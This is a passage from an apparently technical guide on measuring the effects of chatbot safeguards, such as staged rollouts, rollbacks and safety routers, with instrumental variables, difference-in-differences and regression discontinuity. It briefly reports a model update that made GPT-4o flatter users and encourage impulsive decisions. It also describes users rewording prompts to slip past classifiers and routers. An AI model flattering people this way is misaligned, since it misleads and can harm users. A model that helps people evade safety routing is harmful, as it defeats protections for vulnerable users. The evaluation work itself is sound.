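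| Region | Strong | Doubtful, since laws, languages and uses differ | Doubtful, since local rules and products change too | Likely | Region before launch, language, local releases |
| App version | Strong | Fails for the installed version, holds for a random offer of the update | Doubtful, since an update changes many things | Likely | Times of offer and installation, automatic-update setting, contents of the release |
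| Calendar date | Strong | Fails if harm has a trend or the launch follows a spike | Fails if anything else changes that day | Likely | Hour of every release and rollback, traffic by topic |

App version is a poor instrument in the running example. Users with current apps have the mode two-thirds of the time, and their harm rate is 60. Users with old apps never have it, and their harm rate is 20. Using app version as the instrument gives an estimate of $(60-20)/(2/3)=+60$, which is even further from the truth than the raw difference of +26.7, because people who keep old apps were safer to begin with.

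The random offer of an update is a much better instrument than the installed version. In an example from the Android Developers Blog (2018), Google Play offers a release to a random 10% of users, who then choose when to install it. However, the offer brings the whole update, not just the safeguard. If a developer starts rolling out a second release before finishing the first, Google gives it to the same group of users, so they get both releases early.

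Monotonicity can fail between waves even when every wave gets the same safeguard. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adults whom the system takes for minors can verify their age, and OpenAI then stops running age prediction on their accounts. Suppose a platform with this rule wrongly restricts an adult in the first wave, who verifies and is exempt by the time the second wave starts. Had the same adult been in the second wave, they would have been restricted at that point, so being in the earlier wave reduces their exposure. Limiting the comparison to days before the second wave starts avoids the problem.

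Some fields in the table are easy to lose. A platform should save the planned schedule before launch, because the actual dates may reflect early results. It should fix each user's wave and region as of a date before launch, since people can change region or open a new account in response to the safeguard. It should also save the figures managers had at each decision to expand, pause or roll back.

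### Early waves chosen for risk, and expansion that follows harm

Suppose the platform in the running example starts with the users it worries about most, and these early-wave users would have 15 more harms per 100,000 messages than the others even without the rollout. Harm is $38+15=53$ with the flag on, against 50 with it off. The estimated effect of the flag becomes +3 and that of the mode becomes $3/0.4=+7.5$, although the mode still prevents 30 harms per 100,000 messages among compliers. The error is $15/0.4=37.5$, because the formula divides any initial gap between the waves by the change in exposure. A gap of only 12 would bring the estimated effect of the mode to zero.

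A related error occurs when the platform bases expansion on observed harm. Suppose two regions both average 50 harms per 100,000 messages over the long run, but by chance one has 60 this week and the other has 40. The platform turns on the mode in the worse region. The next week both regions return to about 50, so a mode that does nothing seems to have prevented 10 harms per 100,000 messages. Comparing the two regions' changes increases the apparent effect to −20, because the rate fell by 10 in the region with the mode and rose by 10 in the other.

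Even if a flag is assigned at random, the estimate of its effect can be biased if the platform changes the share of users who have it and then pools the whole period. Suppose the flag lowers the harm rate by 12 in every week, and a news event in the second week raises everyone's rate by 30.

| | Share of users with the flag on | Harm with the flag on | Harm with the flag off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
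| Week 1 | 10% | 38 | 50 | −12 |
| Week 2 | 50% | 68 | 80 | −12 |
| Both weeks pooled | 30% | 63 | 60.7 | +2.3 |

The pooled difference has the wrong sign because five-sixths of the messages with the flag on come from the bad week, compared with about a third of those with it off. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a marketing test in which an algorithm kept moving traffic toward the message that seemed to be winning, and the running averages pointed the opposite way from the daily comparisons. The analyst can avoid the reversal by taking the difference within each week and then averaging the differences. Zhao and colleagues avoid it through the design of the rollout. They keep the control group as large as the treatment group at every stage until the last, when everyone gets the feature, and leave all other users out of the analysis. In the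 example, this would make the pooled control rate 75 and the difference −12 again.

Rules for stopping a rollout also determine which estimates a company gets. LinkedIn's algorithm recommends a larger ramp only if the estimated change in important measures is tolerable. When Xu and colleagues replayed it on 484 past experiments, it stopped 29% of them before they reached half of users. It treats a large change in either direction as a risk, so it could also hold back a safeguard that worked very well. If a platform stops rollouts only when harm seems to rise, the safeguards that continue include some whose first-week harm rates were low by chance, and their early figures overstate how much they help.

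A platform may also choose its launch date based on how much harm it expects. *TEA-Time* (2026), a paper on carrying effects from one period to another, requires the timing of a trial to be unrelated to people's potential outcomes. This fails if, say, researchers schedule a drug trial for a season when they expect the disease to be common. Similarly, a platform that launches a safeguard just before an election may get a sound estimate from a randomly assigned flag, but the estimate applies to the election weeks and may be too large for the rest of the year.

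### Other changes on the same date

Internet companies often change several things at once. Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, discuss such "fat hand" interventions, which move several causes of an outcome together. Two examples are OpenAI's October 2025 model update, which came alongside other new safeguards, and ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it automatically places users in the teen experience if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

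OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, and expected the rollout to take about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026), the chatbot may no longer call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. Break reminders appear more often, a study mode can turn on at set hours, and parents get alerts about conversations that suggest an eating disorder. The school year starts at about the same time in many countries. If harm among teenagers fell that September, an analyst could not tell from the launch date alone whether the limits on what the chatbot says about itself, the study mode or the return to school caused the drop.

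OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update that combined new training with "safety summaries," short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The company reports a 50% improvement in safe responses on long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. A comparison of live traffic before and after the update would measure the combined effect of the training and the notes.

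Using a rollback to estimate the effect has the same problems as using a rollout. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The rollout began on a Thursday and was complete by Friday, which left almost no time for a comparison between waves. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the damage. On Monday it started to restore the old model, which took about 24 hours. Comparing users on either side of Monday's rollback would therefore measure the difference between the old model and the new model with corrected instructions, which is probably smaller than the difference introduced on Thursday.

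A safeguard can also change between waves. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) notes that analysts assume a feature stays the same throughout its release, but developers often use feedback from early ramps to improve it. Early and late waves then receive different treatments under the same name. The paper requires at least one ramp of the final version at 50%. The log should record which version of the safeguard was active for each reply, so that the analyst can estimate each version's effect separately.

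The best way to separate the effects of bundled changes is to randomize the changes separately. A platform that adds a stricter mode and a reporting button can divide users into four random groups that get the mode, the button, both or neither. Peysakhovich and Eckles point out that separating the effects requires at least as many instruments as causes, and that each cause has to vary independently of the rest. They use 798 test groups from many past experiments at Facebook as instruments. But if each test is small, two-stage least squares stays biased toward the raw comparison no matter how many tests the company adds, because each group's average exposure still partly reflects the users' own choices.

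### Users who switch, leave or affect each other

Users with two accounts can move risky requests to one account if the stricter mode reaches the other first. Suppose this moves 5 harms per 100,000 messages from flag-on accounts to an equally large group of flag-off accounts. Harm then falls by 5 in one group and rises by 5 in the other, so the mode appears to prevent 10 harms per 100,000 messages even if it changes no replies. Switching models within the same account biases the estimate less, provided the harm rate counts all the user's messages on every model. If it counts only messages to the safeguarded model, harm that has moved to another model will look as if it was prevented.

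Users in the wave that gets the safeguard first may be more likely to leave the platform. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) recommends checking whether users in both arms are active on the same number of days, because its correction for heavy users assumes that they are. When people leave, *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) focuses on those who would stay with or without the treatment, and warns that these users may differ greatly between waves. The estimated effect on them also excludes the people the safeguard drove away, who may include the riskiest users. Measuring harm per assigned user keeps those people in the comparison.

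Covered users can also affect uncovered ones. If the mode blocks a popular way around the platform's filters, people may stop sharing it, and harm may fall among users who don't have the mode yet. Suppose the uncovered users' rate falls from 50 to 46. Subtracting it from the rate of 38 among users with the flag on gives −8, although the rollout lowered their rate by 12. If covered users instead find and share a new way around the mode, estimates from the early waves will overstate the mode's effect once everyone has it.

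Successive ramps, in which a feature reaches a growing share of users, offer some evidence on whether users affect each other. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) starts by comparing users who had a feature in two ramps with users who had it in neither. If users do not affect each other and time shifts everyone's outcome equally, both groups' outcomes should change by the same amount between ramps. The test also assumes that the first ramp has no lasting effects. A safeguard that people gradually get used to would violate this assumption, and their slow response could be mistaken for an effect of one user on another.

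### Difference-in-differences for staggered waves

If the platform did not randomize the order of its waves, an analyst can compare changes in harm instead of levels. *Difference-in-differences* takes the change in a wave that has just received the safeguard and subtracts the change in a wave that is still waiting. Suppose the early wave, which is riskier by 15, has a harm rate of 65 in week 1, when neither wave has the flag on, and the late wave has 50. In week 2 the platform turns on the early wave's flag. Its rate falls to 53, and the late wave stays at 50:

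$$(53-65)-(50-50)=-12$$

Dividing by the 0.4 rise in exposure gives −30. Week 2 alone gave the wrong estimate of +7.5, and adding week 1 corrects it because the initial gap of 15 cancels.

The method replaces independence with an assumption called *parallel trends*. Let $Y_t^{\text{off}}$ be the harm rate in week $t$ if the flag had stayed off. Then

$$E[Y_2^{\text{off}}-Y_1^{\text{off}}\mid\text{early}]=E[Y_2^{\text{off}}-Y_1^{\text{off}}\mid\text{late}]$$

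The waves may start at different levels of harm, but without the safeguard, harm would have to change by the same amount in both. Exposure would also have to change by the same amount in both with the flag off. Getting from −12 to −30 still requires exclusion and monotonicity.

Parallel trends is hard to defend when early waves are riskier, because events often raise harm in proportion to its level. If a news story raises everyone's harm by 20%, the early wave goes from 65 to 78 and the late wave from 50 to 60. The early wave rises by 3 more, so a true effect of −12 appears as −9. An exponential model with terms for wave and week handles this case because it assumes equal percentage changes, but it would be wrong if the story added the same number of harms to each wave. The analyst has to choose between the percentage and absolute scales, and the choice matters more the further apart the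 waves start. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) offers a more flexible model in which a common shock can affect some groups more strongly than others.

Announcements are also a problem, because people can react before the launch. OpenAI said publicly in January 2026 that age prediction would reach the EU within weeks. Suppose early-wave users rush to make risky requests in the week before the mode arrives, raising their rate from 65 to 70. The early wave then seems to fall by 17 instead of 12. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) uses the last period before treatment as its baseline, as most such studies do, and examines how the estimate changes when users anticipate the treatment and trends also differ. An analyst who knows the announcement date can use a week before it as the baseline, but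 must then assume parallel trends over a longer period.

With more than two weeks of data, the choice of comparison waves matters. Suppose the late wave gets the mode in week 3, and the flag's effect grows from −12 in a wave's first week to −20 in its second.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early wave | 65 | 53 | 45 |
| Late wave | 50 | 50 | 38 |

The late wave falls by 12 in week 3, which is the true effect. But the early wave falls by another 8 that week as its own effect grows, so using it as the comparison gives $-12-(-8)=-4$. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) calls such comparisons with already-treated groups "forbidden." If the early wave's effect had grown by more than 12, the mode would have seemed to harm the late wave.

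The usual regression makes this comparison without the analyst noticing. A regression of harm on the flag, with a separate constant for each wave and week, averages the valid estimate of −12 and the forbidden one of −4 to get −8. That is smaller than any of the true effects, which are −12 and −20 for the early wave and −12 for the late one. The regression gives the early wave's second week a weight of −½, so a larger benefit in that week makes the estimated benefit smaller:

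$$1(-12)-\tfrac12(-20)+\tfrac12(-12)=-8$$

The effects of product changes often vary with time. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a *novelty effect*, in which users respond strongly to a new feature and then lose interest, and a *primacy effect*, in which the benefit grows as they get used to it. A safeguard's benefit could grow if people give up on risky requests after repeated refusals, or fade if they learn how to word those requests to get past it. If the early wave's effect fades, the forbidden comparison exaggerates the benefit instead of hiding it.

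The remedy is to compare each wave only with users who don't have the flag on yet. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) explains that estimators built on this rule cannot recover the full effect if everyone eventually gets the treatment. In the example, every wave has the mode in week 3, so the early wave's effect of −20 cannot be estimated from the log. A long-term holdout would make it possible to estimate this effect, but it would leave some people less protected for longer, and the company has to decide whether the knowledge is worth that.

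*Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) discusses whether the best controls are the units that adopt next or those that never adopt. On an AI platform, users who never get the safeguard may just have old apps, which makes them poor controls for everyone else. Users in the next wave are usually more similar to those who already have the safeguard, though they may know it is coming. A random holdout is a better control group than either.

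Most of these methods also assume that the treatment stays on. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) defines staggered adoption this way, and a rollout with a rollback does not fit that definition. Users who had the mode for a week and then lost it may have changed how they write or stopped asking for certain things, so they should not be treated as users who never had it. The simplest solution is to end the analysis on the day of the rollback.

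### Encouragement designs

Some safeguards are optional, such as a setting that users or parents turn on themselves. The platform cannot assign these at random, but it can randomly choose who sees a prompt to turn them on. In this *encouragement design*, the prompt is the instrument. The letter that urged physicians to vaccinate their patients against flu worked the same way.

*Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment* (Zhao, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation to show why the effect of encouraging a choice is a poor substitute for the effect of the choice itself. Each customer is randomly offered one of six membership levels, then chooses among all six. Level 1 has the best outcome, but many people offered it choose level 2, which has the worst. The offer of level 6 therefore has the best average result, and a company that compared offers would promote the wrong level.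 An instrumental variables estimate accounts for the level each customer chose.

Suppose a safeguard is an optional strict mode that 10% of users turn on without a prompt and 18% turn on with one. The harm rate is 48 per 100,000 messages without the prompt and 46.4 with it. The estimated effect among compliers is $-1.6/0.08=-20$ per 100,000 messages.

The exclusion assumption is the main weakness. A prompt that explains the risks of chatbots may make people more careful even if they leave the mode off. If it lowers everyone's harm rate by another 0.8, the estimate becomes $-2.4/0.08=-30$, which is 50% larger than the true effect. Because only 8% of users are compliers, the formula multiplies any direct effect of the prompt by 12.5.

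*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how people react to such messages. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser tool that marked replies as overconfident, flattering or otherwise risky. Nearly all reported greater awareness of the risks, but the researchers found that awareness alone did not necessarily change behavior noticeably. One participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how often the chatbot was flattering. A study of this size could not detect a change as small as 0.8 in 100,000, which would be enough to distort the estimate. A platform can reduce the problem by showing everyone the same warning but giving only a random half the button that turns on the mode. The warning then affects both groups, and the button is the instrument.

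Prompts can also violate monotonicity by reminding some people that the mode is on and leading them to turn it off. The larger limitation is that the estimate describes only compliers, the people who accept a stricter mode because a company suggests it. Few people who plan to misuse a chatbot would do that. To learn how the mode affects their harm rate, the platform has to turn it on for them without asking.

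## When routing can serve as an instrument

A rollout determines which users get a safeguard, whereas a *safety router* checks each message for signs of risk and sends the risky ones to a model that handles them more carefully. A router makes millions of decisions a day, but almost all of them depend on risk. To use routing as an instrument, the analyst has to find the few that were made for some other reason.

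### How safety routers work

By the summer of 2025, ChatGPT had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In early September, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon use this router for safety. If its systems detected signs of acute distress, a reasoning model would answer, whichever model the user had picked. Testing began the same month. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router decides message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT names the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that users' tests suggested the router also switched models for harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's persona. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*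 reported that users could not turn the switching off.

The destination soon changed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on October 3 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a chat model, to respond better to distress and began sending sensitive messages to it instead of a reasoning model, unless the user had selected a reasoning model. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the safety router must have a new destination if it still runs. The release notes from then until August 2026 don't mention safety routing, and ChatGPT began moving to GPT-6 models in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. It is therefore unclear what the router does now.

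In Anthropic's current system, if a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic re-runs the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. The classifier also checks memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger the switch. According to Anthropic's help pages, switching is on by default for Claude Opus 5, but users can turn it off. If they do, a flagged message pauses the conversation until the user edits it or sends it to a less capable model.

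Analysts need the log to record the model that answered, the model the user selected, the risk score, the threshold, the router version, any classifier that blocked the request and whether a fallback model replied. Anthropic's API responses include the last two.

### Why the routing decision is the endogenous treatment

A safety router creates confounding by indication because it selects messages for their risk. Suppose it sends the riskiest 1% of messages to a safer model, which halves their harm rate from 1,000 to 500 per 100,000. The other 99% have a harm rate of 40 per 100,000. The harm rate is still 460 per 100,000 higher for routed messages than for unrouted ones, even though routing lowered their rate by 500.

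Controlling for the risk score does not help if the router follows a fixed rule. Suppose the router sends a message to the safer model whenever its score $S$ is at least a threshold $t$. Then overlap fails at every score, because no unrouted message has the same score as a routed one. A regression that includes the score can still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating, for example from unrouted messages that score 0.5 to routed messages that score 0.9.

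In practice, routers make exceptions, which restore some overlap but are seldom random. On Claude Opus 5, a flagged message may not go to the fallback model because the user disabled switching. Users who disable it may have been blocked before, or may do legitimate work that keeps triggering the classifier. Either way, they differ from other users with the same score.

A usable instrument has to change the destination for reasons unrelated to the message's risk. Four candidates are common:

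| Source of variation | Relevance | Independence | Exclusion | Monotonicity | Messages whose effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | Strong if the router obeys the draw | Holds by design | Likely for the first message | Likely | Those in the score range with random draws |
| New threshold or router version | Depends on how many decisions change | Holds if accounts get it at random, doubtful for a change by date | Fails if the destination changes too | Holds for a new threshold, doubtful for a new version | Those whose destination changes |
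| Jump at a score threshold | Visible in the log | Plausible close to the threshold | Fails if the same score triggers something else | Likely | Those at the threshold |
| Capacity fallback | Strong in busy periods | Doubtful, since busy hours bring different users | Doubtful, since load slows every reply | Likely | Those that lose their routing when capacity runs out |

### Random exploration

A router *explores* when it sometimes picks the destination at random instead of following its rule. Engineers build this into systems that learn from their own logs, because a router that always makes the same choice produces no data on how the alternative would have done. The random draw is an instrument of the same kind as the random rollout flag.

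The probability of each destination usually depends on the score, so pooling all explored messages can reverse the sign of the estimated effect, as pooling weeks with different rollout shares did. The analyst can compare messages within groups that had the same probability, then average the results across groups. If the platform saved the probability of the destination each message got, the analyst can instead weight each message by one over that probability.

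Exploration deliberately leaves some high-risk messages with the less careful model, which is more an ethical problem than a statistical one. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, raise this objection to experiments on social media moderation and add that malicious users could exploit the randomization. This would be easy on a chatbot, where users can often retry a response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* says they can retry any response in ChatGPT. If a router randomized again at every retry, anyone who wanted the less careful model could keep retrying until they got it. Randomizing once per conversation and keeping the result prevents this.

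A platform can also explore in one direction only, by sending a few low-score messages to the safer model while still sending it all the high-score ones. This puts nobody at greater risk if the safer model is in fact safer, but it measures the effect where there is least harm to prevent. Exploring in a narrow band around the threshold is a reasonable compromise, because that is where the platform is least sure which model should answer.

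### New thresholds and new router versions

Suppose a platform lowers its routing threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 and keeps the same scoring model. Messages that score from 0.70 to 0.80 now go to the safer model, and everything that went there before still does, so monotonicity holds. If a random half of accounts gets the lower threshold, comparing messages in that range between the two halves estimates the effect of the safer model on them. If everyone gets it on the same day, the comparison is as weak as any other before-and-after comparison around a launch date.

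A new router version is riskier because it scores every message afresh. Suppose the old version routes 3% of messages and the new one 4%. The new version adds 2% of messages that the old one missed, and drops 1% that the old one caught. Routing prevents 100 harms per 100,000 among the added messages and 300 among the dropped ones. If the platform assigns the versions at random, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.02(-100)-0.01(-300)}{0.04-0.03}=\frac{+1}{0.01}=+100$$

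The estimate makes routing look harmful, although routing reduces harm for every routed message. The numerator correctly measures the effect of changing versions. The new version is worse for users because it stopped routing the messages where routing helped most. The error comes only from dividing by 0.01, which assumes that the new version routed an extra 1% of messages and changed nothing else.

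The platform can remedy this with little extra work by running both versions on every message, logging both decisions, and letting the account's random draw determine which one takes effect. The analyst then knows which messages each version would route, and can estimate the effect separately for the messages the new version adds and the ones it drops. This works best for the first message where the versions disagree, because a different reply can change everything the user writes afterwards.

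The October 2025 change at OpenAI would be a poor instrument even with perfect logs. It combined a new routing destination with a model update, and whether it raised or lowered exposure depends on how exposure is defined. Before October 3, a distressed message from someone using GPT-5 Instant could go to a reasoning model. Afterwards it would presumably stay on GPT-5 Instant. The update therefore reduced exposure to reasoning models but increased exposure to models trained for these conversations.

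### Fallback when capacity runs out

Safer models often need more computing power. In busy periods, a platform may leave risky messages with the ordinary model because the safer one is at capacity, so the choice of model seems to be a matter of chance, unrelated to the message.

ChatGPT's usage limits show that fallback can have several causes. In mid-2026, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours before OpenAI switched them to a smaller model. Limits for free users varied with system conditions, individual usage and guardrails against abuse. Of these, only system conditions are close to random. Heavy users are the ones who exhaust a personal quota, and abuse guardrails depend on the behavior that the analyst wants to hold fixed.

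Even when system load alone causes fallback, independence may fail because different people write at different hours. Suppose a platform routes 90% of risky messages at night and 50% in the busy afternoon, and routing prevents 200 harms per 100,000 routed messages. Without routing, the harm rate per 100,000 risky messages would be 500 at night and 400 in the afternoon. The observed rates are therefore $500-0.9(200)=320$ at night and $400-0.5(200)=300$ in the afternoon. Using time of day as the instrument gives an estimated effect of $(320-300)/(0.9-0.5)=+50$, although the true effect is $-200$.

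Comparing messages sent within the same few minutes removes most of this problem, but server load can still affect harm through channels other than routing. When servers are busy, every reply slows down, including replies to messages that the router would never reroute. Some people then give up, shorten their messages or switch models. If this changes harm, it violates exclusion. Delay can also affect which model answers. For some cybersecurity and biology requests, OpenAI warns users that extra safety checks can take time and lets them retry with a faster, less capable model. Delay caused by the safer model itself belongs in the effect, because it is part of what users get when they are routed.

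If the safer model can take only some of the risky messages, the platform could choose among them by lottery. This would replace a doubtful instrument with random exploration and still use all of the safer model's capacity. A safety team may prefer to route the highest-scoring messages first, which is easy to defend but creates a score threshold that moves with demand.

### The jump at a score threshold

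Suppose a router sends messages with a risk score of 0.80 or more to a safer model. A message that scores 0.801 is hardly riskier than one that scores 0.799, but it is much more likely to reach the safer model. A *regression discontinuity* design uses this jump as an instrument. The design is *fuzzy* if the chance of reaching the safer model jumps by less than 100 percentage points, for example because users can disable switching or because a second classifier sends some messages that score below 0.80 to the safer model.

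Continuity takes the place of independence. If crossing 0.80 had no consequences, average harm and the mix of messages would have to change smoothly there, without a jump. Exclusion and monotonicity are still necessary, but only at the threshold. The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Take the first message in each conversation that scores within a distance $h$ of the threshold, called the *bandwidth*. Weight it by $1-|S-t|/h$, so that messages at the threshold count most.
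2. Fit a straight line of exposure against score on each side, and extend both lines to the threshold. Suppose they reach it at 0.10 from below and 0.70 from above.
3. Do the same for harm, defined here as a harmful reply later in the conversation. Suppose the lines reach the threshold at 400 per 100,000 messages from below and 310 from above.
4. Divide the jump in harm by the jump in exposure:

$$\frac{\lim_{s\downarrow t}E[Y\mid S=s]-\lim_{s\uparrow t}E[Y\mid S=s]}{\lim_{s\downarrow t}E[D\mid S=s]-\lim_{s\uparrow t}E[D\mid S=s]}=\frac{310-400}{0.70-0.10}=-150$$

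Routing to the safer model prevents 150 later harms per 100,000 messages among compliers at the 0.80 threshold. Compliers are the 60% of messages at the threshold that reach the safer model if they score just above it but not if they score just below.

Fitting a line on each side of the threshold matters because harm rises with the score. Suppose it rises by 20 per 100,000 for every 0.01 of score on both sides. If the average harm rate in bands 0.05 wide is 350 per 100,000 below the threshold and 360 above it, comparing the averages would make routing appear to increase harm slightly. A narrower bandwidth reduces the error from fitting a straight line to a curve, but the estimate is noisier because it uses fewer messages.

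These steps amount to two-stage least squares, with crossing the threshold as the instrument and the score as a control whose slope can differ on each side of the threshold. Because the model is linear, a control function with the same controls also gives an estimate of −150.

Users who notice that they have been switched to another model may reword their message until the original model answers. Persistent users then cluster just below the 0.80 threshold, where they raise the harm rate and make routing look more effective than it is. Using only the first attempt helps, but not with people who learned to reword in an earlier conversation. A score of 0.80 may also trigger something else, such as a crisis hotline notice or an alert to a human reviewer, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

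### Comment deletion on Facebook

The closest precedent for applying this design to a safety router is Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study of a Facebook classifier that scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. When it deleted a comment, it also warned the author, and it suspended the author for one day if they had recently broken the rules. The data covered 412 million public comments in English by adult US users from June to August 2022.

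For each discussion thread, and separately for each user, the researchers took the first comment whose score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was within 0.05 of a threshold. They then counted later comments and later *interventions*, meaning comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The table gives their estimates for deletion with 95% confidence intervals.

| Where the effect was measured | Later interventions | Later comments |
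|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 comments | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| The same kind of thread, without the author's own comments | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) |
| Longer threads | +2.3 (−3.0 to 7.6) | +43 (−83 to 169) |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) |
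| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.28 (−0.48 to −0.07) | −9.8 (−42.0 to 22.3) |

In short threads, deletion removed more than half of later interventions and almost half of later comments. Threads just below the deletion threshold went on to get 1.5 interventions and 27.7 comments on average, and deletion reduced these by 0.95 and 13.2. Much of the drop in rule-breaking may simply reflect shorter conversations. If the 13.2 missing comments had broken the rules as often as the average comment in such threads, their absence would account for about 0.7 of the 0.95 fewer interventions.

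Among first-time offenders, the fall in interventions lasted, while the fall in commenting seemed to fade. The paper concludes that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker because the 28-day interval for comments easily includes the 7-day estimate of −4.6, and the sample shrank from about 162,000 users to 60,000 as the follow-up grew longer.

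Hiding comments had no detectable effect on later behavior, even with more than 700,000 first-time offenders in the 7-day sample. Hiding can still be useful because fewer people see a hidden comment. It may also work better on comments with higher scores, but this design cannot measure that.

Several checks support the design. Scores did not bunch on either side of the thresholds, small changes in bandwidth made little difference to the estimates, and deletion had no apparent effect on users' earlier behavior. But the outcome depends on Facebook's own detection. A user who learned from a deletion to phrase threats more carefully would have fewer interventions without being less threatening. According to the paper, comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the estimates compare deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deleting a comment that would otherwise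 have stayed visible.

The estimates apply only at the thresholds. They are what a platform needs when deciding whether to move a threshold slightly. They are much less informative about how much harm a router prevents overall, because the most dangerous messages score far above the threshold, and the log has no evidence of what would have happened to them on the ordinary model.

### Carry-over between messages

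In a chatbot conversation, each reply affects the user's next prompt. A careful answer may calm someone down, or a refusal may lead them to reword the request and try again. Messages in the same conversation are therefore not separate experiments, even if the router makes a separate random draw for each.

Suppose a conversation has two risky messages, each with a harm rate of 400 per 100,000 if the ordinary model answers both. Routing a message to the safer model halves its own harm rate, and routing the first message also halves the harm rate of the second. If both are routed, the harm rates fall to 200 for the first message and 100 for the second, an average reduction of 250.

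If the router flips a coin for each message, the difference between routed and unrouted first messages is −200, which is correct. On the second message, half of the unrouted messages follow a routed one, so their average is 300 instead of 400. The routed ones average 150, so the difference is −150. The average over both messages is −175, which understates the benefit by 30%. The estimate falls short even though the coin flips are fair, because the comparison group has already received part of the treatment. If routing instead provokes users into trying again, the same comparison can overstate the benefit, because the extra harm appears on later messages whether or not the router routes them.

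A conversation-level instrument avoids this. The platform draws once to determine whether the router is active for the whole conversation. Comparing the two groups gives the full −250. The platform can make the draw when the first risky message arrives instead of at the start, since conversations without risky messages would add only noise. But it should not restrict the comparison to later messages that the router flags. If routing calms most users, the ones who still trigger the router later are the hardest cases, and the routed group will look worse than it is.

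When routing is drawn once per conversation, exposure also has to be measured over the whole conversation. The harm rate on the fifth message depends on how all five messages were routed. Dividing the change in harm on that message by the change in its own exposure attributes the effects of earlier exposure to the fifth message's exposure, which violates the exclusion restriction.

Message-level draws are still useful for the narrower question of whether the safer model gives a better reply to the current prompt, and the same traffic yields many more of them. The cleanest version uses the first draw in each conversation and counts harm only in the immediate reply, before carry-over can begin. A regression discontinuity can use the first message near the threshold in the same way. If it counts later harm, as in the example above, the −150 also depends on what the router does next. Some messages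 just below 0.80 lead to another risky message that the router does send to the safer model, so the estimate compares routing now with perhaps routing later.

Some effects outlast the conversation. ChatGPT's safety summaries, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time, carry warning signs into later conversations. OpenAI also bases some of its cybersecurity and biology checks on recent account activity. If the platform randomizes each conversation separately, routing one on Monday can change how it treats an unrouted one from the same account on Tuesday. Randomizing once per account keeps both conversations in the same group but leaves far fewer independent draws.

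## Estimating the effect of an intervention that is either on or off

In the running example, the rollout flag identifies the effect on compliers, −30 harms per 100,000 messages, but not the effect on flagged accounts or old apps, which the company may also need for its decisions. Bringing the mode to old apps is worth the engineering work only if it would prevent harm there, and the abuse team may want to know what its flagged accounts would do without the mode. A control function can produce estimates for these groups, but it requires a model of how users come to have the mode and an assumption about how harm varies among them.

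### Selection as a place in a queue

Line up all users by how readily they get the mode, and give each a rank $U$ between 0 and 1, with the readiest first. The ranks are evenly spread, so $U$ has a uniform distribution. Let $p(z)$ be the share of users who have the mode when the flag is $z$. A user has the mode if their rank is at most that share:

$$D=1\ \text{ if }\ U\le p(Z),\qquad D=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

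In the example, $p(0)=0.2$ and $p(1)=0.6$. Flagged accounts have ranks up to 0.2, the rollout group has ranks from 0.2 to 0.6, and accounts on old apps have the rest. Turning the flag on moves the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.6 without changing any account's rank, so no account loses the mode. Edward Vytlacil proved in 2002 that this rule assumes no more than the usual instrument conditions. *On Heckits, LATE, and Numerical Equivalence* (Kline and Walters, 2017) explains that the rule restates monotonicity and independence in other notation.

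Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues, in *From LATE to MTE*, call $U$ a person's unobserved "resistance" to or "distaste" for treatment, and their main example is college attendance. On an AI platform, a high rank on $U$ need not reflect a preference. For example, a user with an old phone may want the stricter mode and still be the last to get it.

### An interval instead of a control variable

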